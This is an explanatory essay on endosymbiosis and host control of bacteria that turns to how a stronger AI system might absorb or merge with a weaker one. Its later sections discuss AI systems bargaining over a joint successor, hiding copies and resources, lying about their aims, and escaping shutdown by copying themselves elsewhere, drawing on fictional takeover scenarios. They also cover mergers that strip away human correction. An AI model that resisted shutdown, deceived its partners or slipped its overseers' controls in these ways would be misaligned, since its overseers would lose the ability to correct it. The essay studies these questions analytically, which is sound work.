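Some amoebae of the genus *Paulinella* live by photosynthesis, using two large green bodies called chromatophores. Chromatophores descend from a cyanobacterium (a photosynthetic bacterium) that entered the amoebae's ancestor 90 to 140 million years ago, long after a different cyanobacterium became the chloroplast. The chromatophore's genome has about a million DNA letters and some 870 protein-coding genes, a third of what its ancestor had.

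The host's nucleus now contains about 60 working genes from the chromatophore's bacterial ancestor and about 170 genes from other bacteria. Gene transfer therefore helped to build this organelle, but most of the hundreds of different proteins it imports come from the host's own genes.

The first direct evidence of import came from two small photosynthesis proteins whose genes had moved to the nucleus. Researchers gave the amoebae a radioactive label for newly made proteins and blocked either the chromatophore's ribosomes or the host's. They found that the host's ribosomes made both proteins, which then joined chromatophore-made proteins in a working complex. They also found one of the two in the Golgi apparatus, where cells sort proteins for delivery. This suggests that the host adapted its existing delivery system.

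Imported proteins shorter than 90 amino acids have no obvious address signal. Those longer than 250 carry a signal about 200 amino acids long, and usually only the first 50 or so are cut off on arrival. Structural evidence from 2025 suggests that these proteins enter already folded, whereas most proteins bound for the inside of a mitochondrion fold after they arrive. Protein import has therefore evolved more than once, in different ways.

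The host also supplies part of the machinery that copies the chromatophore's DNA. *Loss of key endosymbiont genes may facilitate early host control* identifies four of the necessary proteins that only the nucleus encodes, all with the address signal. Both genomes encode another, and its nuclear version also has the signal, so the nuclear gene may be replacing the chromatophore's. But the nuclear versions contain unusual stretches that might stop them from working, and an address signal does not show that a protein works.

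When the amoeba divides, one chromatophore goes to the daughter cell, and the two partners' division cycles are closely synchronised. Synchrony alone doesn't show which partner sets the timing, and the imported copying proteins are better evidence of host control.

### The nitroplast

The marine alga *Braarudosphaera bigelowii* contains a single nitrogen-fixing cyanobacterium, UCYN-A. *Nitrogen-fixing organelle in a marine alga* (2024) renamed it the nitroplast because it imports proteins encoded by the alga and divides as part of the alga's cell cycle. Karnkowska, García-Cunchillos and Sałek (2026), in *Living together*, accept it as an organelle, the fourth known to have arisen from a prokaryote that gave eukaryotes a new function. The others are the mitochondrion, the chloroplast and the chromatophore. The evidence concerns one form, UCYN-A2, which *Comparative Genomics Insights Into the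 Evolutionary Disparities* distinguishes from its closest relative, UCYN-A1.

The alga and the bacterium have evolved together for about 91 million years. The bacterium's genome has shrunk to 1.4 million letters. It has lost the genes for fixing carbon and for the kind of photosynthesis that releases oxygen, but it has kept the full set for fixing nitrogen. The alga supplies sugars and other carbon compounds in exchange for fixed nitrogen.

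More than 350 of the alga's proteins enter the nitroplast. Buehler reported in *Science News* that they account for about half of the proteins inside it. Many fill gaps left by genes the nitroplast has lost. One of them probably replaces an enzyme that bacteria use to begin making any protein, so the nitroplast seems to need a host protein even to use its own genes. About 62% of the imported proteins have an extra stretch at the tail end that appears to direct them to the nitroplast, whereas the signals that direct proteins to mitochondria are usually at the front.

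Researchers have found no genes that moved from the nitroplast to the alga's nucleus. A few transferred genes may have changed too much to recognise, but they could hardly account for most of the 350 proteins. This is the clearest evidence against the older view that gene transfer is a necessary step, because it shows that replacement by other genes in the nucleus can be enough.

X-ray images show that the alga's organelles, including the nitroplast, line up before cell division and divide in a fixed order. Researchers do not yet know what cue the nitroplast responds to. The alga can lose its nitroplast in culture if researchers supply nitrogen compounds, so the nitroplast's dependence on imported proteins does not guarantee that the alga will keep it.

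### The bacterium inside *Angomonas*

The best evidence for host control of division comes from *Angomonas deanei*, a single-celled parasite of insects. Each cell contains one bacterium, which supplies it with haem (an iron-containing molecule), some amino acids and building blocks for DNA. The bacterium's ancestor entered the lineage 40 to 120 million years ago. The bacterium's genome is now about 0.8 million letters, smaller than the nitroplast's, yet researchers have found few host proteins in or on the bacterium.

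To look for more host proteins in the bacterium, Hammond, Chmelová and colleagues (2026), in *Subcellular proteomics reveals a blueprint for endosymbiont integration in trypanosomatid Angomonas deanei*, broke the cells open and spun the contents at increasing speeds, because proteins from the same compartment tend to settle together. Of the 430 proteins the team confidently assigned to the bacterium, only 11 came from the host's genes. Four were already known, and the team confirmed a fifth by attaching a fluorescent tag. Earlier work had found three others that this analysis did not place in the bacterium, so there are now 14 candidates, six of them unconfirmed. The method misses scarce proteins, but host proteins are clearly less prominent here than in the nitroplast.

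All the host proteins found at the bacterium so far are of eukaryotic origin. The one gene known to have been transferred encodes an enzyme that makes the amino acid proline. This enzyme goes to the glycosomes, host compartments that cluster around the bacterium. The bacterium cannot make proline, so it probably gets it from the glycosomes. A transferred gene can therefore make a bacterium depend on its host even if the gene's protein never returns to the bacterium, as long as the host supplies what the protein makes.

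The bacterium still forms its own division ring on the inside, but it has lost most of its other essential division genes. The host supplies a second ring on the outside, made of ETP9, a protein from the same family as DRP1, which divides human mitochondria. Researchers could not produce living cells that lacked any working copy of the ETP9 gene. When they reduced the amount of the protein, the bacteria grew into long filaments instead of dividing.

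Maurya, Cadena and colleagues (2025), in *Host-encoded ETP2 is involved in recruiting the dynamin-like protein ETP9*, found that a second host protein, ETP2, helps this ring to form. They disrupted both copies of its gene and examined 425 cells. About 32% were distorted and contained filamentous bacteria, 20% had no bacterium, and 3% were pairs of host cells that had almost separated but were still joined by one undivided bacterium. The remaining 45% looked normal.

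The same change had no visible effect on a strain of *Angomonas* without bacteria, so ETP2 seems to work specifically on the bacterium. When the team reduced ETP2, the bacterium's inner rings still formed, but ETP9 no longer gathered into an outer ring. Reducing ETP9 left ETP2 rings in place. ETP2 therefore acts first and helps bring in ETP9. The cells that looked normal may have used the fragment of ETP2 that the disrupted gene could still make, or ETP9 may sometimes reach the right place without ETP2.

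These failures also harmed the host. Many distorted cells had several flagella but only one enlarged nucleus. Although the host controls the bacterium's division, it still depends on the bacterium, and cells of this strain die if they lose it.

Neither protein appears to have come from the bacterium. ETP9 arose from a duplicated host gene involved in dividing mitochondria and taking material into the cell. ETP2 has no known relatives outside this group of parasites, so it either evolved from DNA that previously encoded no protein or has changed too much for its relatives to be identified.

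A related parasite, *Novymonas esmeraldas*, took in a different bacterium more recently and controls it with another adapted protein. The original version of this protein sits in the membrane around the nucleus. According to *You can go your own way*, a second version has about 25 extra amino acids that direct it to the bacteria, where it controls their number and position.

### Unions made in the laboratory

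Researchers can also combine organisms that have never lived together. Brockhurst and colleagues warn that these unions tend to be highly unstable and to grow slowly at first, so experimenters usually have to build in some dependence between the partners or select for the union in every generation.

In 2018, Angad Mehta, Peter Schultz and colleagues put *E. coli* into baker's yeast and made each organism depend on the other. The yeast could not respire because its *cox2* gene was defective. The bacteria could not make thiamin, a vitamin that the yeast supplied. The researchers gave the bacteria a carrier that exported ATP to the yeast, along with proteins that probably kept the yeast from digesting the bacteria. They then grew the cells on food that yeast cannot ferment, so the yeast needed the bacteria's ATP. The yeast continued to carry the bacteria for more than 40 doublings.

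In 2022, Mehta's group put engineered cyanobacteria into yeast that could not respire. Photosynthesis by the cyanobacteria supported the yeast's growth, and the combined cells multiplied for at least 15 to 20 generations. Both experiments show that an exchange of nutrients and energy can keep two species living together for a while before any genes move between them. Because the researchers designed the exchange, the experiments do not show how one would begin.

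In 2024, Gabriel Giger, Julia Vorholt and colleagues relied more on evolution after injecting bacteria into the fungus *Rhizopus microsporus*. When they injected *E. coli*, the fungus built internal walls that stopped a symbiosis from developing. It tolerated *Mycetohabitans rhizoxinica*, which lives naturally in other strains of the same fungus, and a few of the fungus's spores carried the bacteria into the next generation. The team repeatedly selected spores that contained bacteria and grew new fungus from them. At first the bacteria severely reduced the fungus's fitness, but this harm shrank greatly over the rounds of selection as mutations accumulated in the fungus's genome. The fungus adapted to bacteria it had just begun to inherit, but only because the researchers discarded every spore without them.

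Bacteria can also adapt quickly. Brockhurst and colleagues describe an experiment that replaced a stinkbug's natural symbiont with laboratory *E. coli*. The insects did poorly at first. After two years of being passed from insect to insect, the *E. coli* supported the insects' growth, lived in the organ that normally houses the symbiont, and reached the next generation on the eggs. The bacteria lived outside the insect's cells, so this was not strictly an endosymbiosis.

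The evolved *E. coli* had mutations in one of two genes, *cyaA* or *crp*, that regulate how the bacterium uses carbon. These mutations turned down the activity of hundreds of other genes. Putting just one of these mutations into the original *E. coli* made it helpful to the insect. The evolved bacteria also grew worse outside the insect, the same trade-off that *Vibrio fischeri* showed after adapting to new squid.

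None of these experiments gave the host the kind of control seen in *Angomonas*. Eva Nowack, one of the researchers who discovered that system, suggested in a release published by idw that a similar mechanism might one day let a cell's nucleus control an artificial endosymbiont.

### Which mechanisms come first

The cases combine the mechanisms in different ways:

| Partnership | Age or duration | Genes moved to nucleus | Host proteins in or on the bacterium | Inherited by host's offspring | Host control of division |
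|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Paulinella* chromatophore | 90–140 million years | About 60 | Hundreds | Yes | Synchronised; host supplies DNA-copying proteins |
| Nitroplast | About 91 million years | None found | More than 350 | Yes | Synchronised; cue unknown |
| *Angomonas* bacterium | 40–120 million years | 1 | 14 candidates | Yes | Yes, through ETP2 and ETP9 |
| Rhizobia in *Medicago* | Renewed in each plant | None needed | Hundreds of effectors | No | Yes, effectors stop reproduction |
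| *E. coli* in yeast | More than 40 doublings | None reported | None reported | Yes | None reported |
| *Mycetohabitans* in new fungus | Repeated rounds of spores | None reported | None reported | Yes, at first rarely | None reported |
| *E. coli* in stinkbugs | 2 years | None reported | None reported | Yes, on eggs | None reported |

Host control can clearly precede gene transfer. *Medicago* controls bacteria that have not transferred any essential genes to it, and *Angomonas* divides its bacterium using proteins unrelated to the one gene it acquired. Inheritance can also precede large-scale import of host proteins. *Epithemia* diatoms, a group of single-celled algae, have passed on nitrogen-fixing bacteria for 12 to 35 million years. Researchers have found only six host proteins associated with these bacteria, and have not shown that any of them enter the bacteria.

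Sørensen and colleagues propose a sequence of events that fits these cases. The host first sends in a few effectors that stabilise the partnership. Later, a host protein that can do the same job as a bacterial one happens to get in. The bacterium can then lose its own gene for that job without immediate harm, after which it depends on the host. Once a general import system with a standard address signal evolves, hundreds of proteins can follow. Some of these proteins may be encoded by genes that came from the bacterium, but none have to be.

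However, a host can import proteins into an organelle without keeping it permanently. The single-celled predator *Rapaza viridis* steals chloroplasts from the algae it eats and keeps them only temporarily. Osaka Metropolitan University's *Stolen chloroplasts maintained by host-made proteins offer clues to plant cell origins* (2026) reports that the predator sends its own proteins into them. This is easier than importing proteins into a bacterium, because chloroplasts evolved import channels long ago.

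Having only one endosymbiont per cell may help explain why so few genes moved in *Angomonas* and the nitroplast's alga. Like the red alga with a single mitochondrion, they have little chance to release the DNA inside it. *Paulinella*, by contrast, has two chromatophores per cell and about 60 transferred genes. This inference rests on very few cases, and a host's access to genes from other bacteria probably matters too.

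These cases don't establish the order of events for the mitochondrion, because all the hosts are eukaryotes that already had mitochondria and reused existing machinery to control their new partners. The outer ring in *Angomonas* evolved from machinery that divides mitochondria, and *Paulinella* delivers proteins through its Golgi apparatus. The mitochondrion's host may have lacked both. A partner's age is also a poor guide to how many host proteins it receives, since the nitroplast and the *Angomonas* bacterium may be equally old but differ greatly in that number. The *Angomonas* bacterium may not be becoming an organelle at all.

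The natural cases are also all survivors. Even if nearly every lasting union has host control, control may not be what makes unions last, because hosts may also have evolved it in most of the unions that failed, and those left few traces. Researchers can record failures in the laboratory, such as the fungus that walled off *E. coli*, but they are more likely to publish the unions that worked. Karnkowska and colleagues also point out that hosts kept in culture can lose bacteria they don't strictly need, so the loosest partnerships are the easiest to miss.

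Cereal weevils provide rare evidence of a symbiosis that ended. Their ancestors carried the bacterium *Nardonella*, as many other weevils still do, but a different bacterium replaced it about 20 million years ago. The replacement still has a genome of 4.5 million letters, yet the weevil already regulates its growth and location with a small protein called ColA. Antibodies that recognise ColA also bind to *Nardonella* taken from another weevil, which suggests that weevils first used the protein to control *Nardonella* and kept using it after the new bacterium arrived.

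## What it would mean for a stronger AI system to absorb a weaker one

Two AI systems might be able to negotiate how they combine, which gives them options that the mitochondrion's bacterial ancestor lacked. In trade, each system keeps its own aims and resources and exchanges something with the other. In a joint succession, the two build a new AI system that serves a compromise between their aims and takes over from both. In absorption, the stronger system ends up with the weaker one's abilities and decides whether the weaker one continues to exist. The weaker one's aims may still count, but only if the stronger one allows it.

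The mitochondrion's history most resembles absorption, since the host's nucleus holds most of the genes and the host's machinery copies them. This comparison is an inference from the biology, whereas the proposals for AI mergers started from the example of companies.

### Trade between unequal systems

AI systems already trade on people's behalf. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which the company's Claude models bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees, with no human stepping in. In two of the market's four parallel runs, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model, or by the smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, which are substantial differences given the median price of $12. Yet people rated the fairness of the two models'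 deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides.

The experiment shows that a weaker negotiator can get worse terms without the people it represents noticing. If two AI systems negotiated a merger, the same could happen to the weaker one. But the models in the experiment were bargaining over other people's property, so we can't infer from it what terms an AI system would accept for itself.

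### Why AI systems might merge instead

In *trade or merge?*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2008) began by comparing two ways companies can cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss opportunities because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these costs but increases agency costs, the losses that arise when those who run an organisation have different interests from those they work for.

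Dai argued that AI systems could merge without lasting agency costs by building a third system programmed to serve a weighted average of their aims, then giving it all their information and assets. They would have to check its aims only once, during construction, which Dai thought much easier than verifying what code an existing AI is running. If this is right, any society of AI systems might voluntarily merge into one.

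### What the weights do

A utility function is a rule that scores possible outcomes, with higher scores for those that better serve a system's aims. Let A be the score an outcome gets from the stronger system's utility function, and B the score it gets from the weaker one's. The successor would then maximise

U = wA + (1 − w)B

where w is a number between 0 and 1 that reflects the stronger system's bargaining power. The two systems must also agree on the scales of A and B, because doubling every B score would have the same effect as doubling the weight on B.

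*Values handshakes* quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who imagines one AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another that wants to turn it into thumbtacks. If both know that the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war, then instead of fighting they could build a successor that makes 60% paperclips and 40% thumbtacks.

However, setting w to 0.6 does not guarantee a 60–40 mix. Suppose the successor has 100 units of resources and uses x of them for paperclips. If each system values every unit equally, then U = 0.6x + 0.4(100 − x), which simplifies to 40 + 0.2x. This is highest when x is 100, so the successor makes no thumbtacks, even though the thumbtack system's goal has a 40% weight.

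The weaker system does better if extra units matter less the more a system already has. If each system's score is the square root of its units, an even split gives U = 7.07 and using everything for paperclips gives 6. The best split is about 69 to 31, which gives 7.21. These are the best splits for two different weights:

| Score for n units | Split when w = 0.6 | Split when w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
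| n | 100–0 | 100–0 |
| √n | 69–31 | 99–1 |
| log n | 60–40 | 90–10 |

A weaker system would therefore need to know how the successor would act, as well as what weight it had been promised. In the first row, the weaker system could still get something if some resources suited its aims better. With w at 0.6, the successor would use a resource for thumbtacks if it could make more than 1.5 times as many thumbtacks as paperclips from it. With w at 0.9, it would need to make more than nine times as many.

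Bargaining power also depends on how much each side fears a conflict. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a fictional scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In it, two AI systems, Deep-2 and Agent-4, would probably lose a war against Elara-3, which is allied with the United States. They still get three quarters of outer space, because Elara-3 wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause and would rather take a small share than risk losing everything. The scenario illustrates why a party's share may differ from its chance of winning, though it is not evidence of what would happen.

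### Why a compromise may not be a standard rational agent

A few weeks after proposing mergers, Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, identified a problem with the weighted average. Suppose one AI wants paperclips and another wants staples. Each scores an outcome 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes its chosen item, and 0 otherwise. At most one of them can succeed, and both fail if they fight a ruinous war or take half the universe each.

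Suppose a successor would have an 80% chance of success if it pursued paperclips and a 78% chance if it pursued staples. If U weights the two goals equally, its expected value is 0.40 for paperclips and 0.39 for staples, so the successor would always pursue paperclips. The staple system would then have no chance of success, so it would refuse to merge. Adjusting the weights would only change which system refused.

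A coin toss between the two goals would give the paperclip system a 40% chance of success and the staple system a 39% chance, which both might prefer to war. But for the successor, the toss has an expected U of 0.395, lower than pursuing paperclips. Under standard decision theory, a random choice between two options is never better than both. The two systems might therefore agree to build a successor that tosses the coin, but not one that is rational in the standard sense.

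They could instead toss the coin first, then build an ordinary maximiser for whichever goal won. The successor would be rational in the standard sense. But the losing system would have a strong reason to back out before handing anything over, so the agreement would need some other means of enforcement.

Differences in belief cause a similar problem. The economist John Harsanyi showed that a fixed weighted sum is enough when the parties share the same beliefs. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) studies what happens when they do not. In its example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Alice is 90% sure the cake is red, and Bob is 90% sure it is green. Each scores a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0.

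An even split gives each of them 20. But if the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Critch and Russell prove that no robot with fixed weights can follow this policy, and that any policy such a robot can follow is worse for at least one of them. The weights have to shift towards whoever predicted better. If the weights start equal and the cake is red, they become 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob, matching the probability each had given to red. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 27, while splitting it scores 20 and giving it to Bob scores 3.

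Such a deal could be bad for the weaker partner even though it agreed. If Alice is right about the odds, Bob will get an average of 3, not the 27 he expects, and would have done far better with an even split. Likewise, if the stronger of two AI systems is also better at predicting events, the successor will give the stronger system's aims more and more weight and the weaker system's less, although both expected to gain.

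### The expropriation problem

So far, the main question has been what the two systems would agree to. Enforcing the agreement is a separate problem, and it is hardest when one side is much stronger. The stronger system could promise compensation in return for a peaceful takeover, then take the compensation back. The argument has five steps:

1. A fight would be costly for both systems, and the stronger one would probably win.
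2. Both would therefore do better if the weaker system accepted a takeover and received compensation.
3. After the takeover, the stronger system controls everything, including the compensation.
4. It can then serve its own aims better by taking the compensation back, and nobody can stop or punish it.
5. The weaker system can foresee this, so it does not accept the takeover.

Suppose the stronger system has 80 units of resources and the weaker one has 20. A fight would destroy 5 units on each side, and the winner would take the remaining 90. If the stronger would win with 90% probability, it can expect 0.9 × 90 = 81 units from fighting, and the weaker can expect 0.1 × 90 = 9. Both would do better if the stronger absorbed the weaker without a fight and gave it 10 units as compensation, because the stronger would then have 90. But if the stronger could later take back those 10 units, the weaker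 would end up with nothing, so it would do better to fight for an expected 9.

Replacing the fight with a lottery would not solve the problem. The systems could roll a ten-sided die and let the weaker one win if it landed on one particular number. But if the stronger system lost the roll, it could fight anyway and win nine times out of ten. The weaker system's overall chance of being taken over would be 99%, compared with 90% if they had fought without rolling.

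Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and James Fearon identified it as one of the main reasons why rationally led states might go to war. The fourth step is the easiest to challenge. To protect its reputation, a stronger system that wanted to make similar deals with others might keep its promise, and one whose aims included honouring agreements would keep it for that reason alone. But the stronger system would have no reputation to protect once there was no one left to deal with, as would happen at the end of Dai's series of mergers.

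Mitochondria have lasted without any such promise. Most hosts still need what mitochondria do, and the oxymonads could probably lose theirs because they had a substitute. By analogy, a weaker AI system would be protected as long as the stronger one could not replace its work, but it would lose that protection if the stronger one acquired its abilities.

### A handover in which neither side loses

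One proposed answer is to hand everything to a successor that both sides have built and checked. Tim Freeman suggested that an AI could prove what code it runs by letting another AI watch the construction of its replacement. Dai adapted the idea to mergers and called it secure joint construction. The two systems would agree on a program, build a machine to run it while each side monitored the work, and then transfer their resources to the machine and shut down.

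One side might still keep its resources after the other had handed over everything. Dai's solution was to program the successor in advance to carry out the compromise only if both systems transfer their resources. If only one does, the successor acts exactly as that system would have acted. Neither system can then lose by going first, provided the successor can act for it as well as it could have acted for itself.

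This arrangement would also address the expropriation problem, because the stronger system would no longer exist as a separate party that could take the compensation back. A system designed to honour the deal would control the stronger system's resources. The weaker system would need to secure this arrangement before giving up its ability to fight, since it would have nothing to bargain with afterwards.

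A real transfer would take time. *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, describes a gradual one. American and Chinese AI systems jointly design a successor called Consensus-1, and each country replaces its old systems with it under international monitoring. If one side defected when the replacement was 30% complete, it would have to fight the 30% of its own infrastructure that already ran the new system, along with all of its adversary's infrastructure.

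This deterrent works best when the two sides are about equally strong. Suppose strength depends only on resources. If each side starts with 50 units, a side that defects after transferring 30% of its resources has 35 units against 65. But a system that starts with 80 units and defects at the same point still has 56 against 44. It would keep its advantage until it had transferred 37.5% of its resources. A weaker partner would therefore be safer if the stronger one transferred a large share first.

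The later scenario from the AI Futures Project describes another way to prevent defection. Agent-4 and Deep-1, the predecessor of Deep-2, form "something akin to a 'corporate merger'", with hundreds of thousands of copies of both working throughout one company's operations. Neither is replaced, but the two are so intermixed that it is hard for either to betray the other. This is closer to a fate-binding mechanism than to a joint successor. It is also less secure for Agent-4, because the company soon shuts down all the copies derived from it.

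### Faked code and missing utility functions

An AI system could show its partner one program while running another. Building a new machine together partly solves this problem, because both sides can check it and neither has to trust the other's existing code. But they would also have to confirm that all the old copies had shut down and that neither side had hidden any resources. That would be difficult because software can keep copies in many places. *AI 2027* argues that hiding would become risky once most of each country's infrastructure ran the successor, because the successor would hunt down hidden data centres.

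Watching the construction also can't reveal whether either side lied about what it wanted. A system could claim to need a larger share than it did, or change its aims beforehand to strengthen its claim. Its partner might detect this from training records or past behaviour. But a system clever enough to be a difficult partner might also be able to mislead, so it is unclear which side would have the advantage.

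A more basic objection is that AI systems may have no explicit utility functions to combine. The 2023 discussion *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* makes this point and compares AI systems reading each other's code to people trying to cooperate by looking at each other's brain scans. A modern AI model's behaviour depends on its weights, the huge set of numbers it learned in training, and nobody can simply read its aims from them. Researchers could run a copy in a test environment, but according to the discussion, AI systems would probably find reliable testing hard for the same reasons people do.

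Dai replied in that discussion that AI systems that improve themselves may eventually adopt utility functions, or some other stable statement of their values, because this would make them harder to manipulate and better able to coordinate. Dai added that systems without utility functions could still negotiate and jointly build a successor whose values were a compromise. The closest human comparison Dai gave was a couple having and raising children together. Another participant suggested letting both neural networks score a situation and adding their scores.

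Dai's second reply is stronger because it doesn't require AI systems to take any particular form, but it makes checking harder. If the successor is a neural network, both sides need a reliable way to tell what it will do once it controls their resources. *AI 2027* says that building a successor to carry out such a compromise is impossible today and would become easy only once people had worked out how to align superintelligent systems. Adding two networks' scores also raises the earlier problem of scale, because one network might produce much larger numbers than the other for reasons unrelated to bargaining power.

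If these checks fail, the partner with more to lose has more reason to refuse. This will often be the weaker one, because it would be less able to recover its position if the successor broke the bargain.

### Systems that people can correct

A joint successor may also be impossible if only one of the two systems is corrigible, meaning that it lets people shut it down or change how it works. In 2019, Dai argued that such a system seemingly could not merge with one that was not corrigible, or was corrigible in a different way. If the corrigible system's developers can shut down the successor, they can shut down something that also serves the other system's aims, so the other system would have little reason to hand over its resources. But if the successor is not corrigible, the corrigible system has helped to remove the control it was meant to preserve.

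Dai worried that if merging makes AI systems more powerful, those that people can correct may lose out to those that can merge freely. The argument is persuasive when a correctable system faces one that rejects all human control, but weaker when both have human overseers. The overseers could agree to control the merged system jointly, much as two merging companies agree on a new board.

The argument also applies only to voluntary mergers. A stronger system could absorb a corrigible one by taking its abilities and discarding the controls that give its overseers authority. A corrigible system might therefore be unable to join a compromise but still be vulnerable to a takeover.

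### Survival and the service of aims

In evolutionary terms, a mitochondrial lineage succeeds if it continues to be copied. It has no aims that its host could serve or ignore. An AI system could have aims, in the sense that it reliably steers towards some outcomes over others. It might then survive a merger without achieving any of them, or achieve them without surviving:

| | Its aims are served | Its aims are ignored |
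|---|---|---|
| It continues | Trade on good terms | Absorption for its abilities alone |
| It does not continue | Replacement by a faithful joint successor | Deletion |

The two fictional scenarios illustrate the difference. In *AI 2027*, the American system, Agent-5, is replaced by Consensus-1, which serves the aims of both systems that designed it. In the later scenario, the company stops running Agent-4 but keeps its weights in case the company changes its mind. Those weights could last indefinitely without advancing Agent-4's aims. Agent-4 avoids this outcome only because it has already sent copies of itself elsewhere.

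Even a system that is still running may have lost its original goals. A stronger system could retrain a weaker one to pursue different goals, then run a million copies of it. The weaker system would have succeeded as the mitochondrion did, by being copied many times, but it would have failed completely at its original goals.

Survival still matters if continuing to exist is one of the system's aims. *AI 2027* describes individual copies of one system as indifferent to being shut down, although the collective they form tries to preserve itself. Survival can also be useful for other aims, because a system that shuts down in favour of a joint successor can't object if the successor later abandons the compromise.

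Whether the union benefits the weaker system also depends on the baseline, as it did for Law and Dieckmann's exploited species. In the example with 100 units, compensation of 10 is better than the 9 units the weaker system could expect from a fight. But it had 20 units before the stronger system threatened it, so even if the stronger system kept its promise, the weaker one would have half of what it started with.

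## Moving a weaker AI model's abilities into a stronger one

A weaker AI system loses its protection once a stronger one can do its work, so it matters how easily abilities move between models. In the cell, a copy of a gene reached the nucleus, began to work there, and became the only copy once the mitochondrion lost its own. AI developers can do something like the first two steps by training one model on another's outputs, combining the weights of two models, or attaching a small model to a large one and letting the large one learn the small one's job. The comparison with gene transfer is an inference, since the research on these methods does not mention mitochondria.

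### Training on another model's outputs

In distillation, developers train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, compare three versions of the method:

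1. The teacher answers a set of prompts, and the student learns to reproduce the answers.
2. The teacher answers the prompts, and the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token.
3. The student answers the prompts, and the teacher supplies only the probability it would have given to each token the student wrote.

The student model gets more information from the teacher's probabilities than from its answers alone. If the teacher gives "cat" a probability of 70% and "dog" 25%, an answer containing "cat" doesn't show the student how likely "dog" was.

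Distillation works between models of different designs because the student only has to match the teacher's outputs, not its internal structure. But distillation requires suitable prompts, access to the teacher and a round of training.

Developers usually distil a strong model into a smaller, cheaper one, but absorption would go from the weaker model to the stronger. Burns and colleagues tested training in that direction in 2023, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. As *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the method, they first trained a small model on correct answers. They then trained a large model on the small model's answers, mistakes included. Finally, they trained the same kind of large model on correct answers to find out how well it could have done. They measured success as

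performance gap recovered = (large model taught by small model − small model) / (large model taught correctly − small model)

If the small model scores 60%, and the large one scores 80% after learning from it and 90% after learning from correct answers, the large model has recovered two thirds of the gap between 60% and 90%.

Later researchers have improved the results by choosing which of the weak model's answers to use. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) gives each answer a trust score and filters out the unreliable ones. In tests of world knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy games, strong models trained on the remaining answers matched and sometimes beat models trained on the official answers, partly because the selected answers were sometimes better than the official ones. *DC-W2S* (2026) applies a similar selection method to biological reasoning.

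A strong model that outperforms its weak teacher can't have learned everything from it. *DC-W2S* attributes the improvement to the better internal representations the strong model already has. The weak model's answers may mainly show the strong model which task to perform, which it then does using abilities it already has. This is closer to gene replacement, in which the nucleus uses a gene it already had, than to gene transfer.

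### Combining the weights of two models

Merging combines the weights of two models by arithmetic, usually without further training. Developers normally start with two copies of one base model and fine-tune them, which means training each further for a different task. They then add the changes from both copies to the base:

merged weight = base + a × (A − base) + b × (B − base)

A and B are the values of the same weight in the two copies, and a and b determine how much of each change to keep. If a weight is 2.0 in the base, 2.6 in one copy and 1.8 in the other, keeping half of each change gives 2.2, the average of the two copies. Keeping both changes in full gives 2.4.

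This arithmetic makes sense only if weights at the same position in both models do the same job. *Can Heterogeneous Language Models Be Fused?* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains why it fails for models from different families. The models may have different numbers of layers or layers of different sizes, so many weights have no counterpart. Even where two parts do the same job, they may represent information differently, and adding their weights then produces noise. *Rethinking Heterogeneous LLM Merging* (2026) describes how to get around the first problem by enlarging the smaller model or cutting down the larger one until their dimensions match. Weights at the same position may still do different jobs after this change.

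Chen, Zhou and their team worked with adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers train while leaving the main model unchanged. They trained a separate network to translate adapters from the Qwen family of models into changes to an adapter for a Llama model. Across six tests of extracting information from text, the resulting model scored an average of 71.4 out of 100, compared with 63.2 for a method based on distillation and 78.4 for training Llama directly on each task. Developers can therefore transfer abilities between model families through weights, but this method requires more than simple arithmetic because the translating network needs training and example data.

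Merging can destroy an ability even when both models have the same base. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one copy of a small model to grade how harmful medical requests were, and another to refuse harmful requests written to trick it. The first graded 77% of requests correctly, and the second refused 88% of the trick requests. They then merged the two models in four ways, weighting both equally. The merged models still refused 81% to 85% of the trick requests, but none graded more than 13% of requests correctly, which is worse than guessing among the four grades.

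The training for refusal had changed the weights four to five times as much as the training for grading, so its changes dominated. When Choudhary and colleagues gave both copies the same amount of training data, three of the four methods still lost the grading ability. The fourth produced a model that graded 20% correctly but refused only 29% of trick requests. The team tested only one small model and did not try weighting the two copies unequally, which might have preserved more of both abilities.

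Merging also can't provide some abilities because neither model has them. In *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, Zhou and Rodolà (2026) studied models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. In 23.7% of cases, a model trained on two such tasks together uncovered a secret word that the other model was hiding. No merge of two models that had each learned one of the tasks exceeded 12.6%.

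A gene is much easier to move intact than a model's ability. It is a separate stretch of DNA, and its sequence can stay the same when a copy moves. A model's abilities are spread over many weights, and each weight can contribute to many abilities, so merging models alters the abilities they already had.

### Learning the job of an attached module

The third method starts with two models that work together. Many language models process images with a separate vision encoder, a model that turns a picture into lists of numbers. A small connecting network converts these lists into a form the language model can use. As long as the encoder stays separate, the language model needs it to process images.

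Wang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Vision as LoRA*, transferred the encoder's job into the language model. LoRA is a common type of adapter that can be added into the main model's weights after training. The language model had about 7 billion weights and the vision encoder about 0.6 billion. The team proceeded in four steps:

1. They froze the language model's weights, then added adapters and a small input layer for images.
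2. They trained the adapters so that the language model's response to an image, layer by layer, resembled the vision encoder's.
3. At the same time, they trained the model to write captions for the images.
4. They added the adapters into the language model's weights and removed the vision encoder.

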